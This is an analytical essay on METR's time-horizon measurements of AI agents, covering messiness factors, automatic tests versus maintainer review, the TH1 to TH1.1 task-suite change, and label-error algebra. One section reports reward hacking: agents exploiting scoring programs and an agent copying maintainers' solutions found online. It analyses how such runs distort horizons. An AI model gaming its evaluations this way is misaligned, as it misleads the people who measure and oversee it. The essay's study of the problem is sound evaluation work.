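METR itself found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video tasks. The largest body of contrary evidence comes from ordinary office and professional work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) drew on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of the tasks in each occupation. The researchers kept tasks on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10 percent of a worker's time, and had GPT-5 write short, realistic examples of them. Each of 41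 AI models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered some of these examples in at most 700 words. People who had worked in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take.

The paper first appeared in April 2026, and the July version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. An answer counts as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits, and raters thought so 60 percent of the time.

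Mertens and colleagues found that success fell only slightly with task length. If a task has a predicted success rate of 60 percent, one ten times as long has a rate of about 53 percent. With the slope they calculate from METR's data, it would be 34 percent. In 11 of the 22 job families, they found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success. Computing and mathematical jobs, the family closest to METR's tasks, had nearly the same shallow slope as the rest, so the subject of the work can't be the main reason for the difference from METR's slope.

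The very short tasks in METR's suite don't explain the gap either, because METR's slope stays steep without them. Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but half of the times would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Barry's figures imply that METR's own estimates are typically off by about a factor of two. Workers' guesses may be less accurate, but probably not by enough to account for the whole gap. This calculation leaves out random disagreement between raters, which would also flatten the curve.

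The format of the test is a more likely explanation. Each example is about 150 words, contains all the necessary information and requires one short written answer. In a real job, a task might take a week because someone has to gather that information, work in several programs and consult colleagues. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their examples leave out much of this. Their result is good evidence that human time poorly predicts the quality of a single written answer, but weak evidence about agents that must carry out hundreds of dependent steps.

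A curve this flat makes the time horizon almost meaningless. The published coefficients for all 41 AI models together imply a 50 percent horizon of about 100 hours, which is near the upper end of the task lengths in the survey, and an 80 percent horizon of about three seconds, which is far below nearly all of them.

The doubling time is misleading for the same reason. Mertens and colleagues calculate 2.7 months for frontier models, against METR's figure of about four, but they warn against relying on it. On a flat curve, a small rise in the success rate lengthens the horizon a lot. With the steeper slope from METR's data, the same yearly gain in the odds of success would give a doubling time of nine or ten months. They prefer to report the success rate at a fixed task length. On tasks of about an hour and a half, frontier models went from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over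 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. A doubling time of 2.7 months implies that the horizon grew almost fiftyfold over the same 15 months.

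## Clean tasks, messy tasks and what counts as success

METR's tasks require many more steps than the written answers that Mertens and colleagues tested, but they are still much tidier than ordinary work. They are self-contained, and a program scores them. Both features can lengthen the measured horizon, because agents may do worse when a job is unclear, and because a person might reject work that a program accepts.

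### Why the tasks are so tidy

METR has practical reasons for scoring tasks automatically and keeping them self-contained. Six runs on each of 228 tasks produce more than 1,300 results for each new model, and having people review them all would be slow and expensive. Self-contained tasks also let METR measure how long outsiders take. Someone who needed three weeks to learn a company's systems could not finish in the eight hours METR pays for.

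In its March 2025 paper, METR lists five ways its tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be and how much judgment it requires. The agent has no colleagues or competitors. It rarely has to ration a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, partly because METR wanted to limit the cost of human baselines. The agent's surroundings usually stay the same unless it changes them. Witkin cites this list to argue that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic.

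### The 16 messiness factors

To measure how much such differences matter, METR drew up 16 properties that it expected to be common in real work and difficult for agents:

| Messiness factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it represents or comes from a real job, and nobody has cut it down to something easier |
| Limited resource | the agent must ration something it can't replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
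| Hard to reset | the agent can't easily get back to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | a weaker professional would have more than a 20 percent chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | conditions that affect success change even when the agent does nothing |
| Unclear cause and effect | the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused a result |
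| Scoring not fully automatic | a person judges part of the result, or some rules go unchecked by the program |
| Unstated requirements | the result must be useful for its purpose as well as meet the written conditions |
| Unclear scoring | the agent doesn't know exactly what counts, and this affects what it should do |
| Exploited weaknesses | an opponent takes advantage of the agent's mistakes |
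| No means of checking | the agent has to work out for itself how to test its answer |
| Real-time coordination | the agent must work with others or manage several processes at once |
| Self-modification | the agent must change its own code or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | the agent must become permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | the agent needs facts it could not have known beforehand |
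| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

METR's example of unclear cause and effect is speeding up a network of computers that sometimes slows down or fails for reasons the instructions don't mention. If the network fails just after the agent has changed something, the agent can't tell whether the change caused the failure. An example of a task with an unstated requirement is training a small language model to a given accuracy. A model that took a minute to produce each word could meet the written conditions and still be useless.

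Two contractors and a METR researcher marked which of 16 messiness factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and the number of factors was the task's messiness score. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The suite therefore allows a comparison of clean and moderately messy tasks, but it has no task as messy as an ordinary research project.

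### How much messiness lowers success

Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so a plain comparison would mix the effects of messiness and length. METR therefore compared agents' success on each HCAST task with the rate predicted from the task's length. Each additional messiness factor lowered success relative to the prediction by about eight percentage points, and the messiness score explained about a quarter of the variation in the differences between actual and predicted success.

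For tasks at an agent's 50 percent horizon, an eight-point drop lowers the success rate to 42 percent. With a slope of 0.8, one extra messiness factor therefore shortens the horizon by about a third. If each additional factor had the same effect, going from three factors to nine would shorten the horizon more than tenfold, but this extrapolates beyond the messiest tasks in the suite.

The estimate is probably somewhat too high, since METR chose factors that it already thought agents struggled with. METR warns that the score may work less well for models from a different period. At the time, two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required agents to work out a hidden function when each test was costly. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 usually passed a related task that involved finding the formula behind a set of data.

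A small experiment also showed that messiness can affect people and agents differently. METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of research papers, replaced the file names with meaningless ones, and no longer told the test-taker which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 percent. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the report was actually called the "ARA report". The model often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. With vaguer instructions, it searched more widely. With only about a hundred runs in total, the improvement could be chance, but there is no sign that the changes made the task harder for the agent, as they did for people.

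Agents improved at a similar rate on cleaner and messier tasks, which is the most important finding for the trend. METR divided its tasks into a less messy and a more messy group. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups from the start of 2023. Success was lower throughout in the messier group, but METR found no plateau there.

This is good evidence that agents were not improving only on the cleanest tasks. It is much weaker evidence about real projects, because no task in the messier group has more than eight messiness factors. Both groups also share most of the features that make the suite tidy, including automatic scoring.

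### Tests and human reviewers

The way METR scores a task can change the horizon even when the agent's work is the same. Some tasks have a sliding score, which METR normally converts into a pass or a fail. When it kept the partial scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. METR considers the higher figure an overestimate, because averaging half marks is usually easier than matching human performance half the time. Partial credit also makes progress look faster, since sliding scores are more common on long tasks.

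Human review has a larger effect in the opposite direction. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic and human scoring on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran the maintainers' tests on its code without showing it the tests.

The code passed all the tests in 38 percent of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. That is close to what one would expect from a model with a one-hour horizon, so by this measure the tasks were about as hard as METR's own. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge, meaning to add to the project's code. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. These were their problems:

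| Problem | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written | 100% | 91% |
| Poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Passing the tests is evidence that the main function works, but it reveals little about the quality of the rest of the work. Reviewers estimated that the four submissions would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole job. The agent's work could still save someone time, even though a strict reviewer would count it as a failure.

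Four submissions is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were good enough to merge, four in a row would be rejected about 6 percent of the time. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

### Would maintainers merge the code?

A larger study fixed several of these problems. In March 2026, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches, which addressed 95 of the 500 bugs and requests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient towards the AI models.

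The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. METR took this as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary, and divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with a 34 percent approval rate therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the five models' average approval rate was about 32 percent, 24 percentage points below their average pass rate of about 56 percent on the automatic tests. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while some broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the original bug.

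The gap doesn't prove that the models can't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different valid solution. In METR's study, maintainers checked 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues covered. In this sample, the tests were therefore much more often too lenient than too strict.

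The adjusted approval rate is about 57 percent of the test pass rate. If that ratio were the same for short and long tasks, an agent would have to pass the tests 88 percent of the time for half its work to be acceptable. Its 50 percent horizon under human review would then equal its 88 percent horizon under automatic scoring. With a slope of 0.8, by this rough calculation, that would be about a twelfth of its 50 percent horizon under automatic scoring.

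### Runs that exploit the scoring program

Automatic scoring also leaves room for reward hacking, which METR's reviewers use AI to help find. According to METR's summer 2025 progress report, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

In METR's August 2025 comparison, the agent sometimes cheated without tampering with the scoring program, by finding the maintainers' original solution online. METR excluded those runs, then checked every other run on the same tasks and found a few more cases.

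Excluding such a run is different from counting it as a failure. Suppose an agent attempts a set of 16-hour tasks. A third of its runs succeed honestly, a third exploit the scoring program and a third fail. Estimating the horizon from these tasks alone, with a slope of 0.6, gives:

| Treatment of exploited runs | Success rate | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 67% | 51 h |
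| Leave them out | 50% | 16 h |
| Count them as failures | 33% | 5 h |

The effect on METR's actual fit would be smaller, because the fit includes shorter tasks. Still, the horizon of a model near the top of the suite could depend heavily on how often the model cheats and how METR scores those runs. Counting exploits as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have completed the task without cheating. Any exploits that reviewers miss still count as successes.

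### Tasks that require judgment

METR's November 2026 update added tasks without simple automatic tests alongside the much longer software tasks. Kinniment and colleagues focus on abilities relevant to AI research and development, where choosing a good question can matter as much as writing working code.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

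The second task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used in September to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same set and on Sunlight, a task in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

Models seem to be getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model could reach the bar without producing a single useful design, perhaps because the bar requires only basic competence. These ratings have no units of time, so they can't show whether models are improving as quickly here as on METR's software tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

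METR now limits some of its claims to verifiable tasks. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

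### A constant gap or a growing one

Success rates are almost certainly lower on messier tasks and under stricter review. The effect on forecasts depends on whether the horizon on messy work grows as fast as the one METR measures. If the messy-work horizon is always a tenth as long, it lags by 3.3 doublings, which is a little over a year at a doubling time of four months, or almost two years at seven months. If it grows more slowly than METR's, the lag keeps increasing.

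The gap may grow because AI companies train their models on tasks that a program can score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR's choice of tasks could add to the difference. According to its note on limitations, METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage within one or two years. Progress on these tasks may be faster than on work in general, because METR is less likely to include tasks that will stay out of reach for longer.

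The merge study offers weak evidence, as METR acknowledges, that the gap between test pass rates and approval rates is growing. Adjusted approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap appears to shrink.

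Even if the gap really widened in percentage points, the horizon wouldn't necessarily have grown more slowly. Judging by the number of patches that passed the tests, pass rates rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had always approved 57 percent as many patches as passed the tests, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR found. But if that share and the slope stayed constant, the horizon under human review would remain a twelfth of the horizon under automatic testing, and both would double at the same rate.

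Models also appear to be improving at the parts of the job that tests miss. In the merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. In 2025, METR suggested that AI models might learn to judge messier work well enough to provide the training signal that programs can't. In that case, models' advantage on automatically checked tasks could be temporary.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI companies' own data show the gap is large and growing. He estimates 80 percent horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models by converting their scores on a general capability index to METR's scale. His estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as the one Google reports for its own. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than his estimates between June and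 October 2026.

The difference is too large to ignore, but it is between real work and a converted benchmark score, not METR's own measurements. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam addresses. If one in ten internal requests is impossible, a model has to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Four months is also a short period for measuring growth.

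The comparison of cleaner and messier tasks, the merge study and the ratings of evaluation designs all fit a constant gap at least as well as a growing one. But none of them covers very messy work at several lengths, and long projects are probably messier than short ones. That added messiness could slow growth on real work even if each messiness factor always had the same effect. For example, if real tasks gained one factor each time their length quadrupled, and each factor shortened the horizon by a third, the doubling time on real work would be about 30 percent longer than on tasks of constant messiness. A doubling time of four months would become a little over five.

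## How a change of suite changes horizons and the doubling time

If longer tasks are messier, time horizons would grow more slowly on real work. Errors in the recorded human times can distort the doubling time in the same way, and so can changing the tasks. METR has published enough data to measure the effects of both.

### The algebra of label errors

Suppose a task that really takes a person time *t* has a recorded human time of

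$$t' = c\,t^{\gamma}$$

If *γ* is 1, every recorded time is wrong by the same factor *c*. If *γ* is above 1, the recorded times are too spread out, so a task that is really ten times as long as another appears to be more than ten times as long. Putting the recorded times into METR's formula gives

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big)=\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{\gamma}\,(\ln h'-\ln t')\Big),\qquad h'=c\,h^{\gamma}$$

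The curve fits the agent's results exactly as well as before, but with a horizon of *h′* and a slope of *β*/*γ*. Since ln *h′* = ln *c* + *γ* ln *h*, the constant *c* only moves the trend line up or down, while *γ* makes it steeper or flatter. The doubling time *D* becomes

$$D' = \frac{D}{\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 1.2, a doubling time of 7 months turns into 5.8.

For forecasts, *γ* matters far more than *c*. In the first version of the 2025 paper, METR gave an example starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. Halving every horizon would delay the predicted date by one doubling, or about 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

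For *γ* to be 1.2 across the suite's 10,000-fold range of task lengths, METR would have to overstate the longest times more than sixfold relative to the shortest, since 10,000^0.2 is 6.3. For *γ* to be 1.2 across only the fivefold rise in horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, METR would have to overstate the longer times by only 40 percent relative to the shorter ones.

The fit is equally good for any *γ*, so neither testing more AI models nor cross-validation can reveal the error. Finding it requires timing more people.

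The error does not, however, change the rate at which an agent's log odds of success rise on a task of fixed length. This rate is *β* ln 2/*D*, and *γ* cancels out because it divides both *β* and *D*. With a slope of 0.8 and a doubling time of seven months, the odds of success on any task grow by a factor of 1.74 every seven months, whatever human time METR has recorded for it. When two suites give different doubling times, it is therefore worth checking whether their slopes differ too.

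### SWE-bench as a real case

SWE-bench Verified shows how large *γ* can be in practice. With annotators' time estimates, the horizon on its software bugs doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues give both horizons for six models:

| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
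| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

A straight line through the logarithms of these pairs has a slope of almost exactly 2, so each doubling of the horizon on METR's tasks goes with two doublings on SWE-bench. This is what one would expect if *γ* were 2, and it matches the ratio of the two doubling times.

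The time estimates alone could produce a *γ* this large. METR's baseliners took an average of 33 minutes on the bugs that annotators put at about 4 minutes, and 132 minutes on those put at about 120. A 31-fold range of estimates corresponds to a fourfold range of measured times, which implies a *γ* of about 2.5. That figure is very rough because it comes from seven attempts at six bugs, but it requires no further explanation, such as faster progress on this kind of bug.

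Human time can reasonably be defined as either the time an engineer needs after getting to know the code or the time a newcomer needs. The two definitions give different doubling times for the same models, so the 70-day figure is not simply a mistake.

The gap should shrink as horizons grow. If a newcomer needs an extra half hour to get oriented on any task, *γ* isn't constant. Its local value is *T*/(*T* − 30), where *T* is the newcomer's total time in minutes. That is 4 for a 40-minute task, 1.33 for a two-hour task and 1.03 for a 16-hour task. The SWE-bench comparison dates from when horizons were mostly under 40 minutes. For models with horizons of many hours, orientation time should hardly affect the doubling time, although specialist knowledge still might.

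Trend estimates over such a short period also shift easily for other reasons. The first version of the paper gave a doubling time of 104 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks, and the later version changed it to 143 days, while the SWE-bench figure stayed at about 70 days.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite, TH1, with TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, so TH1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 102 are unchanged from TH1. The new tasks all come from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper was published. Most of the tasks METR removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that an agent could exploit. TH1.1 has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as TH1.

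METR re-measured 14 models. These are the results for six that were at or near the frontier when they came out:

| Model | TH1 horizon (95% interval) | TH1.1 horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min | +29% |
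| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min | +11% |

The old models' horizons fell and the new models' rose, so the trend became steeper. The two largest changes were to the horizons of GPT-5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months apart. On TH1, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's, which is four doublings, or one every 5.2 months. On TH1.1, it was 59 times as long, or one doubling every 3.6 months. About two thirds of the difference comes from GPT-4's fall and one third from GPT-5's rise. An estimate of how fast AI is improving in 2025 can therefore depend on how well a 2023 model does on tasks of a few minutes.

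This pair exaggerates the change, however. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the doubling time falls only from 5.6 months to 5.0. METR's published trends use all the leading models on each suite. The trends since 2023 and since 2024 changed by an amount between these two cases, while the trend since 2019 barely changed:

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Growth per year |
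|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using TH1 for the oldest models | 3.6-fold on both |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold, then 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, then 17-fold |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20 percent faster progress. More precisely, the doubling time is 21 percent shorter, which means 26 percent more doublings per year.

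### Why the long-run figure barely moved

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, partly because some of these models would have required major changes to the program that gives an agent its tools. Its trend since 2019 therefore uses TH1 horizons for these three models and TH1.1 horizons for the rest.

A point has more influence on the slope of a fitted line the further its date is from the average date. Most of the models in the stitched series came out in 2024 and 2025, but the three oldest pull the average date back to around the end of 2023. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is close to that average, so even a 57 percent fall in its horizon hardly changes the slope. The three oldest models, whose horizons are the same in both versions, are much further from it. By a rough calculation from release dates, they account for about 70 percent of the total squared distance from the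 average date. The larger that total is, the less a change in one model's horizon alters the slope.

The two GPT-4 models are at the early end of the series that starts in 2023 and have the most influence on its slope. They account for nearly three quarters of the change in slope across the six models in the table above.

The two doubling times of 196 days are therefore weak evidence that the choice of suite doesn't matter. The stitched line kept its slope because its most influential points didn't change. METR notes that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well, as expected when the middle points fall and the recent ones rise.

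### Tasks or software

METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. It had built the old system, Vivaria, itself. The new one, Inspect, is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. For three models METR ran both sets of tasks on both systems, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
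|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Implied doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 | 101 days | 91 days | 79 days | 74 days |

The doubling times in the last row are based on the 11 months between the releases of GPT-4o and o3. Changing only the tasks shortens the doubling time by about 20 percent, and changing only the software shortens it by 6 to 10 percent, so the tasks account for roughly three quarters of the combined change. This compares only two models, and METR rounded some of GPT-4o's horizons to whole minutes, but the result supports METR's conclusion that the software had a fairly small effect.

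The switch from Vivaria to Inspect sometimes changed individual models' horizons substantially. On the old tasks, it lowered GPT-4o's horizon by 35 percent and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34 percent, from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is chance, since METR also made new runs. But when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to Vivaria's prompts and tools. Only three individual tasks showed a significant gap between Vivaria and Inspect.

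METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, shortly before OpenAI withdrew it. The model's horizon still fell by 35 percent, so the drop must come from the tasks and chance. The November version's larger drop may also include a software effect.

### Which models and which start date

The trends also draw on different sets of models that were the best available at release, 17 for TH1 and 11 for TH1.1. This seems to have had little effect on the change in doubling time. Fitting a straight line to the same six models on each suite, using the horizons in the earlier table, gives doubling times of 172 days on TH1 and 137 days on TH1.1. This 20 percent reduction is almost the same as the one in METR's published figures.

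The start date affects the doubling time more than the suite does. On TH1.1, moving the start from 2023 to 2024 cuts the doubling time from 131 days to 89. The change that came with the new suite was smaller, from 165 days to 131. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found a doubling time of 207 days for all models since 2019, but 172 days when they left out the very short SWAA tasks and started in 2023.

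A faster trend in recent years may reflect a real acceleration, but it can also depend on whether the measured period includes a pause. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, against about 210 historically. The 2024 figure is much longer than the 104 days in the first version of METR's paper, probably because of how the two estimates treat the months before GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. GPT-4o's horizon was hardly longer than that of the GPT-4 version released six months earlier. From that older model to o1, which came out in December 2024, the horizon doubled about every 180 days, compared with about every 100 days if the period starts with GPT-4o.

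The switch to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time by about a fifth for both recent start dates, but the difference between "seven months" and "three months" comes mostly from the choice of years. Anyone comparing two doubling times should therefore first check that they cover the same period.

### Why the published intervals are a poor test

METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR also explains that this isn't a good test of whether the two estimates agree, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 shares most of its tasks with TH1, so the two estimates should be much closer together than the interval suggests.

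For two estimates *A* and *B*, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

Shared tasks make the covariance positive, because an unusually easy task in both suites shifts both estimates in the same direction. This matters when comparing the trends since 2023, which are 2.2 doublings per year on TH1 and 2.8 on TH1.1, a difference of 0.6. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.3 for each trend. If the suites were independent, the difference would be roughly 1.4 times its standard error, which is unremarkable.

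The correlation between simple averages over two overlapping sets of tasks is the number of shared tasks divided by the geometric mean of the two sets' sizes. Counting all 155 shared tasks gives 0.79, and counting only the 102 unchanged ones gives 0.52. With these correlations, the difference is between two and three standard errors. If a quarter of the difference is attributed to the software, the remainder is between 1.5 and 2.3 standard errors.

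This is moderate evidence that the new tasks differ in kind from the old ones and that chance isn't the whole explanation. METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them, and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different trends. Despite the overlap, the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell to 3.6 minutes, below the old interval's lower limit of 4.0.

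METR reasonably considers TH1.1 the better suite because it has more long tasks and fewer faulty ones. But METR could have added a different set of 73 equally good tasks, which could have given a doubling time of 120 or 150 days. The same problem arises with the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026.

### Other fields and benchmarks

Using another organization's benchmark is a more drastic change of suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks from published scores. The benchmarks for science questions, mathematics contests and programming gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were much shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

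Most published scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which can't determine both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. On its own tasks, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25 percent of the full method's, and always within a factor of two.

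The shortcut is less reliable on benchmarks with a different slope. Success on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, falls much more steeply as tasks take humans longer. Assuming too flat a slope for this benchmark made the horizon appear to grow faster than it did, because on a flat curve a small gain in score corresponds to a large gain in hours.

The human times are also much rougher than METR's own:

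| Benchmark | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | Thomas Kwa's own times on 28 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Kwa's typical times while practicing for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
| Mock AIME (a three-hour mathematics exam) | a guess at how test-takers should divide their time |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | two experts' time annotations for each question |
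| OSWorld (using a computer by sight) | the lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for how often people fail |

Adjusting the estimated task times can change the doubling time substantially. For Mock AIME, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then lengthened the times to allow for people who fail, using success rates that fell from 98 percent on the first question to 10 percent on the last. If this means dividing by the success rate, the ratio of longest to shortest time rises from five to about 49, which is roughly a *γ* of 2.4. METR found a doubling time of about three months on this benchmark. By the algebra of label errors, it would be about seven months without the adjustment.

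The adjustment is reasonable, because solution time understates the difficulty of a question that nine in ten people get wrong. But METR doesn't adjust for this on its own suite, where failed attempts don't count. The doubling times of three months on Mock AIME and four months on METR's tasks are therefore not on the same scale, and their similarity is weaker evidence of a common rate of progress than it looks.

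The opposite may be true of LiveCodeBench. Its slope would match the one on METR's tasks only if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, whereas Kwa estimates a factor of five. If 40 were right, *γ* would be about 0.44, and the measured doubling time would be more than twice the true one. METR thinks a factor of 40 is unlikely and suspects that hard puzzles are harder in ways besides taking longer.

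The levels also depend on the range of task lengths in each benchmark. A model that passes about half the questions gets a horizon close to the typical question's length, whether that is two minutes or two hours. A benchmark is most useful while models get middling scores, so its published scores tend to give horizons near the lengths of its own tasks. METR warns that many of its estimates lie outside the range of lengths tested, and that errors can be large far from a benchmark's median length. The cluster between 50 and 200 minutes is therefore less well supported than the finding that agents in early 2025 often failed computer tasks that take people a minute or two.

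Some measures of task length give no usable horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this gradual decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a longer video doesn't necessarily mean more work, because a person can skip to the relevant part. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't significantly predict whether o1 could do it, even though the work resembles METR's tasks.

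Self-driving avoids most of these problems, because the human time is the driving time. METR counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success on a one-hour task. It used crowdsourced records of Tesla's driving software and assumed a constant failure rate, which makes the 50 percent horizon ln 2 times the average time between takeovers. The horizon doubled about every 20 months. The data are imperfect, since drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Even so, errors in human times can't plausibly explain the gap between 20 months and the four months on METR's software tasks. That would require a *γ* of 5, which means that if one task really takes ten times as long as another, METR would have recorded it as taking 100,000 times as long.

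## Adding tasks that take people days or weeks

The enlarged suite of January 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not test whether a model had a week-long horizon. In November 2026 METR published results on much longer tasks. It had already worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a separate benchmark of large programming projects. For tasks this long, both organizations estimate how long people would take, mainly because timing them for weeks is expensive.

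### What it costs to time people for weeks

Suppose METR wants three successful baselines of a 100-hour task, which is two and a half working weeks. It pays $75 an hour, the middle of its range for HCAST tasks, and keeps its usual bonuses of half pay for everyone who finishes and full pay for the fastest. If every attempt lasts 100 hours and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected cost in dollars is

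$$75\times 100\times\left(\frac{3}{q}+\frac{3}{2}+1\right)$$

The first term in the brackets covers the hours of all attempts, including failures. The other two are the completion bonuses and the speed bonus.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Attempts needed | Cost of three baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | $41,000 |
| 50% | 6 | $64,000 |
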